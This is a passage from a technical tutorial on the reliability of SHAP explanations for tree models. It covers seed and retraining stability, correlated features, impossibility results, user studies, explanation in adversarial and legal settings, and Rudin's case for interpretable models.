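Changing the training seed changes the forest's bootstrap samples and its random choices of features. To test whether an explanation depends on the seed, the analyst trains perhaps ten forests with different seeds but the same data and settings, then computes SHAP values for the same cases against the same background data. A feature fails the test if the sign or approximate rank of its SHAP values changes with the seed.

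More trees can fix this. A forest's SHAP values are the averages of its trees' values, and no tree depends on another once the training data are fixed. The standard deviation from seed to seed is therefore

standard deviation between trees / √(number of trees).

If the SHAP value of floor area has a standard deviation of 40,000 between single trees, its standard deviation is about 1,800 between forests of 500 trees and about 900 between forests of 2,000. The analyst can estimate this variation from one forest by computing SHAP values for each tree separately. Averaging the explanations of ten forests of 500 trees gives the same result as explaining one combined forest of 5,000.

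Boosted trees behave differently, because each one corrects the errors of those before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this affects two features that carry nearly the same information. If the first tree happens to cut on a tumour's radius instead of its perimeter, it removes part of the shared signal, and the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to cut on radius again. Over hundreds of trees, this small advantage can become a large difference in SHAP values, although perimeter would have predicted almost as well.

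To measure the effect, the study simulated 5,000 rows with ten groups of five correlated features and repeated the analysis 50 times. Its stability score is the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from pairs of repetitions, where 1 means identical rankings. The study also used a real breast cancer dataset, in which 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value.

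| Explained model | Simulated data, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned boosted model | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Average of boosted models with different seeds | about 0.977 | 0.862 |
| Average of boosted models with different settings | about 0.977 | 0.925 |
| Random forest | – | 0.922 |

A single boosted model with about 15,000 trees scored only 0.938 on the simulated data, so a bigger model made the problem worse. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over models with different settings, but averaging over seeds did just as well there. The gain is modest on the simulated data and much larger on the breast cancer data. The larger gain doesn't measure the effect of seeds alone, because each repetition chose the best of 30 boosted models, and the chosen model's settings could differ between repetitions.

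Forests lack the self-reinforcing part of first-mover bias because no tree is fitted to another tree's errors. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a companion paper, shows that in an idealised boosted model the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of its correlated partner, where ρ is their correlation. This is a factor of 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. For forests, the paper argues without a formal proof that the imbalance shrinks with the square root of the number of trees. The forest's scores of 0.922 on breast cancer and 0.998 on California house prices fit this prediction.

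Forests did less well on their simulated data, where the top five features of two repetitions overlapped by 0.86 on average for their own method, 0.55 for a single tuned boosted model and about 0.38 for a random forest. One possible reason is that each repetition drew new data, whereas the real datasets stayed fixed. Adding trees removes the noise from the training seed but not the noise from the sample of rows.

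A further experiment separated the two kinds of noise by training models on every combination of seven data samples and seven model seeds. For single boosted models, the seed accounted for 41 percent of the variation in importance scores and the data for 38 percent. After averaging over models, the data accounted for 74 percent. An analyst who changes only the forest's seed will therefore probably miss the larger source of variation, but can detect it by also resampling the training rows and refitting the forest each time. If a feature's rank still changes, more trees won't help, and the analyst needs more data or a more cautious claim.

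### Comparing equally accurate forests

Analysts often choose a forest's settings, such as leaf size and the number of features considered at each split, because they give the lowest validation error. Several other settings may do almost as well. To test the explanation, the analyst keeps every forest whose error is close to the best and compares their explanations. Caraker and colleagues used a tolerance of 5 percent on their real datasets.

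The number of features considered at each cut can shift credit between correlated columns even if the predictions hardly change. Suppose a table has d features, two of which are nearly identical and more useful than all the others. If x1 is slightly better than x2, the tree cuts on x1 whenever it is available, and on x2 only when the random draw includes x2 and leaves out x1. With m features drawn at each node, the expected ratio of cuts on x1 to cuts on x2 is

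(d − 1) / (d − m).

With 30 features, drawing 10 at each node gives 1.45 cuts on x1 for every cut on x2, and drawing 20 gives 2.9. If the tree considers all 30, it never cuts on x2 at such a node. The feature that is cut on more often will tend to get larger SHAP values. Real forests are less extreme, because a bootstrap sample can make x2 look better than x1, but drawing more features still shifts cuts from x2 to x1. By default, the random-forest regressor in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, considers all the features at each cut, unlike the R package randomForest.

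An explanation fails this test if, for example, the number of rooms ranks second in one forest and ninth in another, and both forests predict held-out prices equally well. The explanation of each forest may be accurate, but the analyst can't conclude that the data show the number of rooms to be the second most important feature. The report should either give the range of ranks across the accurate forests or name the forest used and limit the claim to it.

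The comparison can extend to other types of model. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* trained a decision tree, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on the same simulated data, with accuracies of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96. In all three, the same two features had the highest mean absolute SHAP values, and the individual explanations formed the same four main clusters. Only the decision tree's explanations also formed many small clusters around these, because each of its clusters corresponds to a leaf. Agreement on the top features was to be expected, because two of the ten features had by far the strongest effect and the simulation drew all ten independently. It is little evidence that models would agree on tables with correlated columns, where different models can rely on different near-substitutes.

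### Grouping correlated features

If a feature fails one of the earlier tests, the analyst should check whether a correlated feature gains what it loses. The following SHAP values, in thousands, are an invented example for one house in three equally accurate forests with different settings:

| | Forest 1 | Forest 2 | Forest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +33 | +15 | +24 |
| Number of rooms | +12 | +31 | +20 |
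| Sum | +45 | +46 | +44 |

In all the forests, the size of the house adds about 45,000 to the prediction, but the share attributed to floor area varies. The analyst should therefore report the total for size and leave out the split. If the total also varied widely, correlation between the two size columns would not explain the instability, and the analyst would need to look for other related columns or more data.

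Adding the SHAP values of two features can give a different result from treating them as a single player. Suppose a prediction contains only a three-way interaction of 12 between floor area, rooms and location. Each feature gets 4, so floor area and rooms add up to 8. If they form a single player instead, that player and location each get 6. Adding is simpler and keeps the explanation consistent with the individual values. A single player is better when it makes no sense to know one column without the other, as with exact duplicates. Either way, the analyst should form the groups from the correlations or the meaning of the columns, not by choosing the combination that gives the most stable result.

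For a pair of features in the global ranking, Caraker and colleagues suggest a simple test of whether they have a reliable order. The analyst trains M models, computes the difference between the two features' mean absolute SHAP values in each, and calculates

Z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √M).

They treat the order as unstable if the absolute value of Z is below 1.96. Suppose floor area scores 2,000 more than location on average across five forests, and the standard deviation of the difference is 3,000. Z is then 2,000 / (3,000 / √5) = 1.49, so the features count as tied. If the differences follow a normal distribution with these values, about one new forest in four would reverse the order. With only five models, 1.96 is a lenient threshold, and an ordinary t-test would use 2.78.

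They also give a formula for the number of models to average, 2.71 × (standard deviation / average difference)². In the example this is 6.1, so seven forests would keep the chance of a reversed order at about 5 percent. If two features are interchangeable, the average difference is close to zero and the required number grows without limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that a complete ranking of such features can't be both stable and faithful to each model, so it is right to report them as tied.

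### Comparing with another method

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found median rank correlations below 0.5.

Disagreement between explanation methods does not necessarily mean that one is wrong, because different methods often measure different things. Some, for example, measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. A random forest's output is a step function, so almost every tiny change leaves it the same, and such a method would give every feature a value of zero. This would disagree with SHAP even if both calculations were correct.

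Sarpong and Commey propose checks to make before calling two explanations contradictory. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares how they treat missing features and which reference data they use. The analyst then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more computation. The methods really disagree only if none of these checks explains the difference.

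More recently, Hwang and colleagues measured how much the choice of background data alone can change an explanation. They explained a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset with the full training data as background, then with smaller backgrounds. The top three features differed from the full-background result in 6 percent of comparisons when the background was 100 random rows, and in 89 percent when it was cluster centres from k-means. Across all the model types, the figure for k-means was between 78 and 90 percent. Yet the k-means runs agreed closely with one another, so anyone who tested only for stability would have chosen the wrong background.

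For a forest, the most useful second method is one that should give the same answer. With the same forest and the same 100 background rows, KernelSHAP estimates the same marginal SHAP values as interventional TreeSHAP, and the two should get closer as KernelSHAP samples more coalitions. If their SHAP values for a house price still differ by several thousand, the likely causes are a different background, a different model output or path-dependent TreeSHAP running by mistake. Testing ten or twenty cases is enough to find such an error.

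Breiman's shuffling test can disagree with SHAP without either being wrong, because it measures a feature's effect on the forest's error, while SHAP measures its effect on the forest's predictions. If a feature has a high mean absolute SHAP value but shuffling it on held-out rows does not increase the error, the forest may be using noise in that feature, or a correlated column may supply the same information.

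### What to report

Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the model and its output, the features, the background, the value function, the algorithm, the mathematical guarantees, the uncertainty, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

The TreeSHAP example uses a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference rows, and its entry under "uncertainty" states that there is no sampling error. That is true of the calculation for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 rows would give slightly different SHAP values. The example also leaves out what happens after retraining. An analyst who has run the tests above can add both pieces of information to the report.

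One sanity check for a forest is to shuffle the house prices among the training rows, refit the forest and recompute the importance scores. The shuffled prices have no relation to the features, so if the feature ranking stays much the same, it reflects something other than the housing market, such as the number of distinct values in each column.

Faithfulness needs a separate test because stable SHAP values can still describe the forest badly. Infidelity, one measure on the checklist, compares the change in the prediction when some inputs are altered with the change that the SHAP values imply. Large differences suggest interactions between features that one number per feature cannot express.

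A completed checklist for the house in the earlier examples could look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Random forest with 500 trees, at least five rows per leaf and a third of the features considered at each cut; one predicted price of 310,000 |
| 2. Features | Floor area and rooms (correlation 0.88) reported together as "size"; signed values added |
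| 3. Background | 500 random training rows in five batches of 100; base value 250,000 |
| 4. Value function | Marginal |
| 5. Algorithm | Interventional TreeSHAP |
| 6. Guarantees | Shapley axioms hold for this forest and background; sum matches the prediction to within 0.05 |
| 7. Uncertainty | Size +45,000 (42,000 to 48,000), location +30,000 (26,000 to 33,000), age −15,000 (−19,000 to −12,000); ranges cover five backgrounds and 20 forests refitted to resampled rows |
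| 8. Sanity check | Rank correlation of 0.08 with the importance scores of a forest fitted to shuffled prices |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Typical error of 6,000 when predicting the effect of changed inputs; same order of size, location and age in all 20 forests |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Some background combinations are unrealistic; split between floor area and rooms is unstable; values are not causal effects |

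The full table belongs in an appendix or next to the code. Two sentences are enough under the chart: "Compared with the average house in the sample, the model adds about 45,000 for size and 30,000 for location, and subtracts 15,000 for age. Refitting the model changed these figures by up to 4,000."

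## What SHAP values cannot establish

The SHAP values in the checklist add up to the prediction and hardly change when the analyst refits the forest, but readers can still draw unsupported conclusions from them. An owner who sees +45,000 for size may expect an extension to raise the predicted price. A buyer may conclude that the forest could not have predicted 310,000 without the location. The bank using the forest may assume the chart helps its staff make better decisions.

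### How the model would respond to a change

In the earlier example, x1 + 2·x1·x2, a feature had a positive SHAP value even though raising it lowered the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if the model could be any member of a rich enough family, no method can reliably infer from one case's SHAP values how the model responds near that case.

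They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user picks a case, a feature and a range around the feature's current value, such as floor areas within 20 square metres of the flat's own. There are two possible answers, for example that the prediction rises over this range or that it falls. The user knows only the SHAP values of this case and may apply any decision rule to them, including one that involves chance. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it answers "falling". Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it answers "rising". The theorem is

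specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a fair coin without looking at the SHAP values scores 0.5 on both and so already reaches this limit. If a rule recognises each falling model with probability at least 0.9, there are some rising models it recognises with probability at most 0.1.

The proof covers every attribution method that is complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its curve were the whole model. Marginal SHAP values have both properties. The theorem does not apply to conditional values when features are dependent, because they are then not linear in this sense. In the sensor example, they attribute 15 points to the sensor that the model ignores.

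There are two further assumptions. Some background rows must lie outside the range the user asks about, and the family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Forests do not meet it exactly because their output changes in steps, but the idea behind the proof also works with steps. Suppose a forest uses only floor area, and a quarter of the background homes fall in each of four size bands. The flat has 90 square metres, and its predicted price is 200 thousand in all three of these forests:

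| Floor area (m²) | Forest A | Forest B | Forest C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80 | 180 | 220 | 180 |
| 80–100 (the flat) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100–120 | 220 | 180 | 220 |
| 120–140 | 160 | 160 | 240 |
| Base value | 190 | 190 | 210 |
| SHAP value of floor area | +10 | +10 | −10 |

Forests A and B give floor area the same SHAP value, although 20 extra square metres raise the prediction in A and lower it in B. The same change affects the predictions of A and C identically, but their SHAP values have opposite signs because their predictions differ for homes above 120 square metres. The SHAP value combines the forest's behaviour for homes similar to the flat with its behaviour for very different homes, and nobody can separate the two from that number alone.

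Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, because a worst-case theorem does not show how often SHAP values mislead in practice. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, they drew a from a standard normal distribution and compared the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope at x = 1. When the background average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the signs disagree for 25 to 50 percent of the models.

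They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test cases for each network. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and tested whether the SHAP values showed which way the prediction would change, or if it would change at all. In almost all the experiments, SHAP did about as well as guessing. On some of the tabular data, gradients and LIME did much better. The experiments included no random forests, so they don't show how often an analyst using SHAP would misjudge one.

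The paper cites a study of cancer trials as an example of such a misreading. The study concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment changes the risk of dying. This does not follow, because positive and negative contributions can cancel to give a value near zero.

### Questions the theorem leaves answerable

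SHAP satisfies both requirements in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, but they prove that meeting these requirements does not allow a user to infer how the model responds. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. Their description is closer to the result of Caraker and colleagues on rankings of interchangeable features.

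Despite the theorem, SHAP values still show how the Shapley rule divides the difference between a prediction and the base value among the features, because that is their definition. The theorem does not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear, because a feature's slope is then its SHAP value divided by the feature's distance from its background mean. It also does not cover dependence plots, which use the SHAP values of many cases, although interactions can make those plots misleading too.

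The gradient of a smooth model correctly describes how its prediction responds to very small changes in the input, but a forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it does not help here. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. One of their examples tests whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model whose output changes only gradually. About 20,000 predictions are enough to detect a 1 percent effect more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms.

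A forest makes this easier when only one feature changes. With 500 trees of 200 leaves each, it has 99,500 cuts. If a thirtieth of them test floor area, the predicted price can change at no more than about 3,300 floor areas, so one prediction between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs gives the forest's exact response for this house with everything else held fixed. When several features change together, the combinations multiply and the analyst has to choose which ones to try, preferably realistic changes such as an extension that adds both floor area and a room.

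### Features that the prediction does not need

The buyer wants to know whether the forest needed the location to reach its prediction. This question can be made precise in logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the case being explained guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

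Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that SHAP can give more credit to irrelevant features than to relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a regression tree that has two features and only three leaves. Its outputs are:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
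|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case being explained, both features are 1 and the prediction is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this prediction, so x1 is relevant. The feature x2 is irrelevant because fixing it alone does not guarantee the prediction, and x1 is sufficient without it.

If the four combinations are equally likely, the base value is 0.75. The average output is 1 when only x1 is known and 1.25 when only x2 is known. The SHAP values are therefore

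- x1: ½ × [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25)] = 0
- x2: ½ × [(1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = +0.25

SHAP gives all the credit to the irrelevant feature. Impossible rows and approximation error cannot be the cause, because all four combinations of feature values occur and the calculation is exact. The features are also independent, so the marginal and conditional rules give the same SHAP values.

An irrelevant feature can also have the largest SHAP value. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions behaves like an alarm that sounds only when it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors has failed. Suppose the alarm is on and all three sensors work. The working sensors alone are enough to keep it silent, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet if every combination of inputs is equally likely, the switch has a SHAP value of +0.17, while each sensor has a value of only −0.12.

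Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to regression models, including ones whose output changes only gradually with the inputs. It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. With five yes-or-no features, Huang and Marques-Silva's lower bound guarantees only 14 functions in which a relevant feature can get a SHAP value of zero, out of about 4.3 billion possible functions. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be much higher.

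### Replies and corrected scores

A common reply is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. On this view, +0.17 is correct because it describes how the alarm is more likely to sound when it is on than when its switch is in a random position. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a measure of importance cannot reasonably give zero to a crucial feature and its largest value to one that does not help explain the prediction. It adds that such examples disprove the usual interpretation of SHAP, that a feature gets zero if it has no influence on the prediction.

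The dummy axiom is weaker than this interpretation. It guarantees a value of zero only for features that never change the output for any row, and x2 does change it when x1 is 0, so SHAP does not violate the axiom. The critics are still right that SHAP values can mislead readers. Someone using them to find out how to change the tree's prediction would start with x2, but changing x2 alone would not change that prediction.

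*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the problems come from the value function, not from Shapley's formula, and Létoffé and colleagues agree. Their corrected scores apply the same formula to a value function based on sufficiency. In its simplest form, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the regression tree, adding x1 to any coalition makes it sufficient and adding x2 never does, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0.

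The correction has drawbacks, particularly for regression. The scores are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and they add up to 1 rather than to a difference in price. It may also take all 30 features in the table to guarantee an exact prediction such as 310,000. Each feature then gets a score of 1/30, so the scores do not distinguish between the features.

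Létoffé and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. The analyst might call a set sufficient if it keeps the prediction within 20,000 of the original, but the scores then depend on the tolerance chosen. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also argues that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old one. Sufficiency must hold for every combination of values, so a single combination that no real house could have can make a set insufficient. The corrected scores are therefore better suited to yes-or-no decisions with few features than to house prices.

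Replacing the marginal rule with the conditional one would not help. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, consider a detector that uses feature B and ignores feature R. The conditional SHAP value of R is

½ × (average output for files with this value of R − average output for all files).

This value can change sign from one collection of files to another, even though the detector stays the same. For example, if the detector does not use a program's text strings, they might still get a positive value where packed malware is common and a negative value elsewhere. Mohseni and colleagues do not dispute the calculation, but they object that it describes a game the analyst has defined, which need not correspond to what makes a file malicious.

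### Effects on people's decisions

Explanations also failed to improve people's decisions in three studies. The most direct recent evidence on SHAP is the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which found higher confidence but no more accurate decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier results, both from 2021. Jesus and colleagues found that people were less accurate with SHAP or LIME than with the raw data alone. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and system.

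Lukassen and colleagues' own experiments concern written explanations. They trained boosted trees to predict a household's weekly electricity use, computed TreeSHAP values for 60 weeks and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turn them into prose. The same two models then acted as judges in place of human readers. In one task, they had to sort each prediction into one of four bands according to how far off it was:

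| Information given with the prediction and the features | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Error statistics for the model | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and error statistics | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Both, plus a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. SHAP values alone led to three more correct answers out of 120. The judges' confidence rose clearly when they had both the SHAP values and the error statistics, but the prose did not raise it significantly further.

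Written explanations also did not improve accuracy in four further tasks. A comparison with placebo texts suggested that adding text raised confidence whatever the text said. When the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, the explanations made the judges less likely to flag an unreliable prediction. These results come from two fairly old language models, so they don't show how people react, but they are a reason to test written explanations on people.

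A written explanation can also contradict the SHAP values behind it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small language model the four main drivers of a credit decision, based on SHAP and LIME. In one case they audited, the text described three of the four as raising the risk of default, although they lowered it according to the scores. The prompt had restricted what the model could write, but nothing checked the result. Comparing each stated direction with the sign of its SHAP value would have caught the error.

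Some results are more favourable, though they concern trust rather than correct decisions, and higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a game-like experiment and found that the form and interactivity of explanations strongly affected how much users trusted a system. It describes interactive counterfactuals, which let users see how a different input would change the output, as promising. The sample was moderate in size, and participants reported their own trust.

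Trust is well calibrated if people rely on a model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) is designed to measure this by having lay participants judge a model's output on 15 images of skin lesions, then comparing their trust with the model's performance on those images. Participants earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they have no incentive simply to trust the model more.

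The evidence on whether explanations in general help users is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found user studies often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. It also describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied, and one with 60 participants in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how good a system was.

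The most defensible reading is that a SHAP chart can make people more confident without making them more accurate. An organisation that wants to give SHAP charts to its staff should therefore test whether the charts improve decisions on its own task. A lender could have loan officers review past applications with and without the charts, include cases the model got wrong, and compare the officers' decisions with what happened to the loans. Asking the officers whether they found the charts helpful would not measure whether their decisions improved.

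### When the provider has an interest in the outcome

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations of single decisions have many uses in cooperative settings but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones. In their terms, an analyst who uses SHAP values to find errors in a forest is in a cooperative setting, because the analyst wants the explanation to be informative. The setting is adversarial when a bank has to explain why it refused a loan, since the bank may want an explanation that the applicant cannot contest.

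Bordt and colleagues base their argument on the fact that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. They explained one person's predicted income with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a method that searches for counterfactuals. The explanations differed even though the person, the data and the boosted-tree model were the same each time. One version of SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large contribution, while DiCE ranked the ninth as most important.

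A researcher can learn from the differences between all four explanations, but a bank can choose to show the applicant only one, and it chooses the settings and the background data. For the rejected loan applicant in the earlier example, income counted towards the rejection only when the applicant was compared with accepted applicants. Both calculations are correct, so an applicant who receives only one cannot tell that the other would have looked different.

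Outside observers have few ways to detect a self-serving choice. They can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, but several different explanations will pass that check. Bordt and colleagues also point out that people learn to trust an expert by testing the expert's explanations over many decisions. An applicant who deals with the bank once cannot do this, and the bank loses little if that one explanation is misleading. A provider can also deliberately manipulate SHAP outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists manipulation among the general weaknesses of post-hoc explanations.

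A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the value function and the background. This would make explanations from different banks easier to compare, but each bank would still choose its own model. An examiner who can run the model learns more by testing it directly, for example by changing an applicant's postcode and checking whether the decision changes. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave the model's owner any discretion would have to ban black-box models in such cases and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

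### What European law requires

Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle how much explanation the General Data Protection Regulation demands. The court ruled on this in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" well enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court,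 which weighs the interests on both sides. A list of SHAP values alone is unlikely to meet this standard, because it does not describe the procedure that turned the data into a refusal. A customer who wants to challenge the decision would also benefit from knowing which changes to the data would have reversed it, which the company can find out by rerunning the model on altered data.

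## Using a model that is interpretable by design instead

A lender can most easily describe the procedure behind a refusal if the model is short enough to print. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions about matters such as credit, bail or medical treatment should use such models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Her argument also matters to an analyst who prices houses, because much of it depends on how much accuracy a readable model loses, which anyone can measure.

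### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model on every possible input would itself be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that their explanation is wrong.

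An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using features that the model itself does not use. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

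This part of the argument is stronger against surrogate models than against SHAP. Marginal SHAP values give zero to a feature the model doesn't use, and they add up exactly to every prediction, so they don't disagree with the model on a tenth of cases, which is the kind of error Rudin describes. But they contain too little information, so two forests with opposite responses to extra floor area could share a SHAP value of +10. Rudin also criticizes explanations that leave out so much that nobody can tell what the model is doing.

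Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On structured data, where each column has a natural meaning, random forests and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules once the analyst has prepared the data well. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance. Reading the models exposed problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

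The best-known example is a rival to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced one that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The long questionnaire is a risk in itself. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one.

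Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO. The organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize. All these examples come from an advocate of interpretable models, and COMPAS is not a random forest, so benchmarks over many datasets are better evidence on how forests compare with such models.

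Interpretable models take more work to build, because finding the best short rule list is a hard optimisation problem and someone who knows the subject has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions this work costs less than a flawed model would. A rule could forbid organisations from deploying a black box for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that interpretable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes.

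### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin's explanation for the small gaps starts from an observation by Breiman that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f with

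error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ,

where error means error on the training data and the analyst chooses the tolerance θ. If the best model misses house prices by 40,000 on average and θ is 1,000, the set contains every model under consideration that misses by at most 41,000.

Suppose every complex model has a simple model whose predictions are within a distance δ of its own. If this set of accurate models contains a complex model and its whole neighbourhood, meaning every model within δ of it, then the set also contains a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates this with a set that has room for four separate neighbourhoods, and so contains at least four simple models.

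Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise makes the set larger. When outcomes are partly random, as with loan defaults, complex models fit the noise and do worse on new data. The analyst then has to restrict the model, and many restricted models perform about equally well. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer never varies.

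The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a simple model lies close to every complex one. A sum of one-feature curves can't come close to a model that relies on strong interactions, however many good models there are. Having many good models therefore makes a simple and accurate one more likely, but doesn't guarantee one of any particular form. Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy way to judge whether such a model is likely to exist, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats as a rule of thumb. The analyst fits several types of model, such as a random forest, boosted trees and a logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for.

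Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which picks its tests one at a time without checking whether another combination would be better. Computers can now search for the most accurate tree of a given size. Rudin now thinks such trees and sparse additive models are good enough for most noisy problems.

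### Supporters and critics

Recent work supports Rudin's argument. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) states that models that are interpretable by design are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* applies the argument to hospital patients and notes that people in finance, where the stakes are similar, have long resisted black-box models.

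One objection is that interpretability still has no formal definition, as the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes. Rudin agrees that no single definition can serve every purpose and wants each field to develop its own. That is reasonable for research, but it makes the stricter of the two rules hard to apply, because a regulator can't ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model exists without first deciding which models qualify.

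A model's size also affects whether it is interpretable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) distinguishes models that a person can work through in their head from models whose parts a person can understand one by one. A person can't work through a list of 5,000 rules in their head, even if every rule is clear. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited decision trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 64 leaves. A deep decision tree from a random forest would not count as interpretable in that study.

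Critics also argue that some accuracy gaps are real. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that models that need no explanation cannot solve many real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This is the strongest reply in medicine, because a less accurate model also harms patients.

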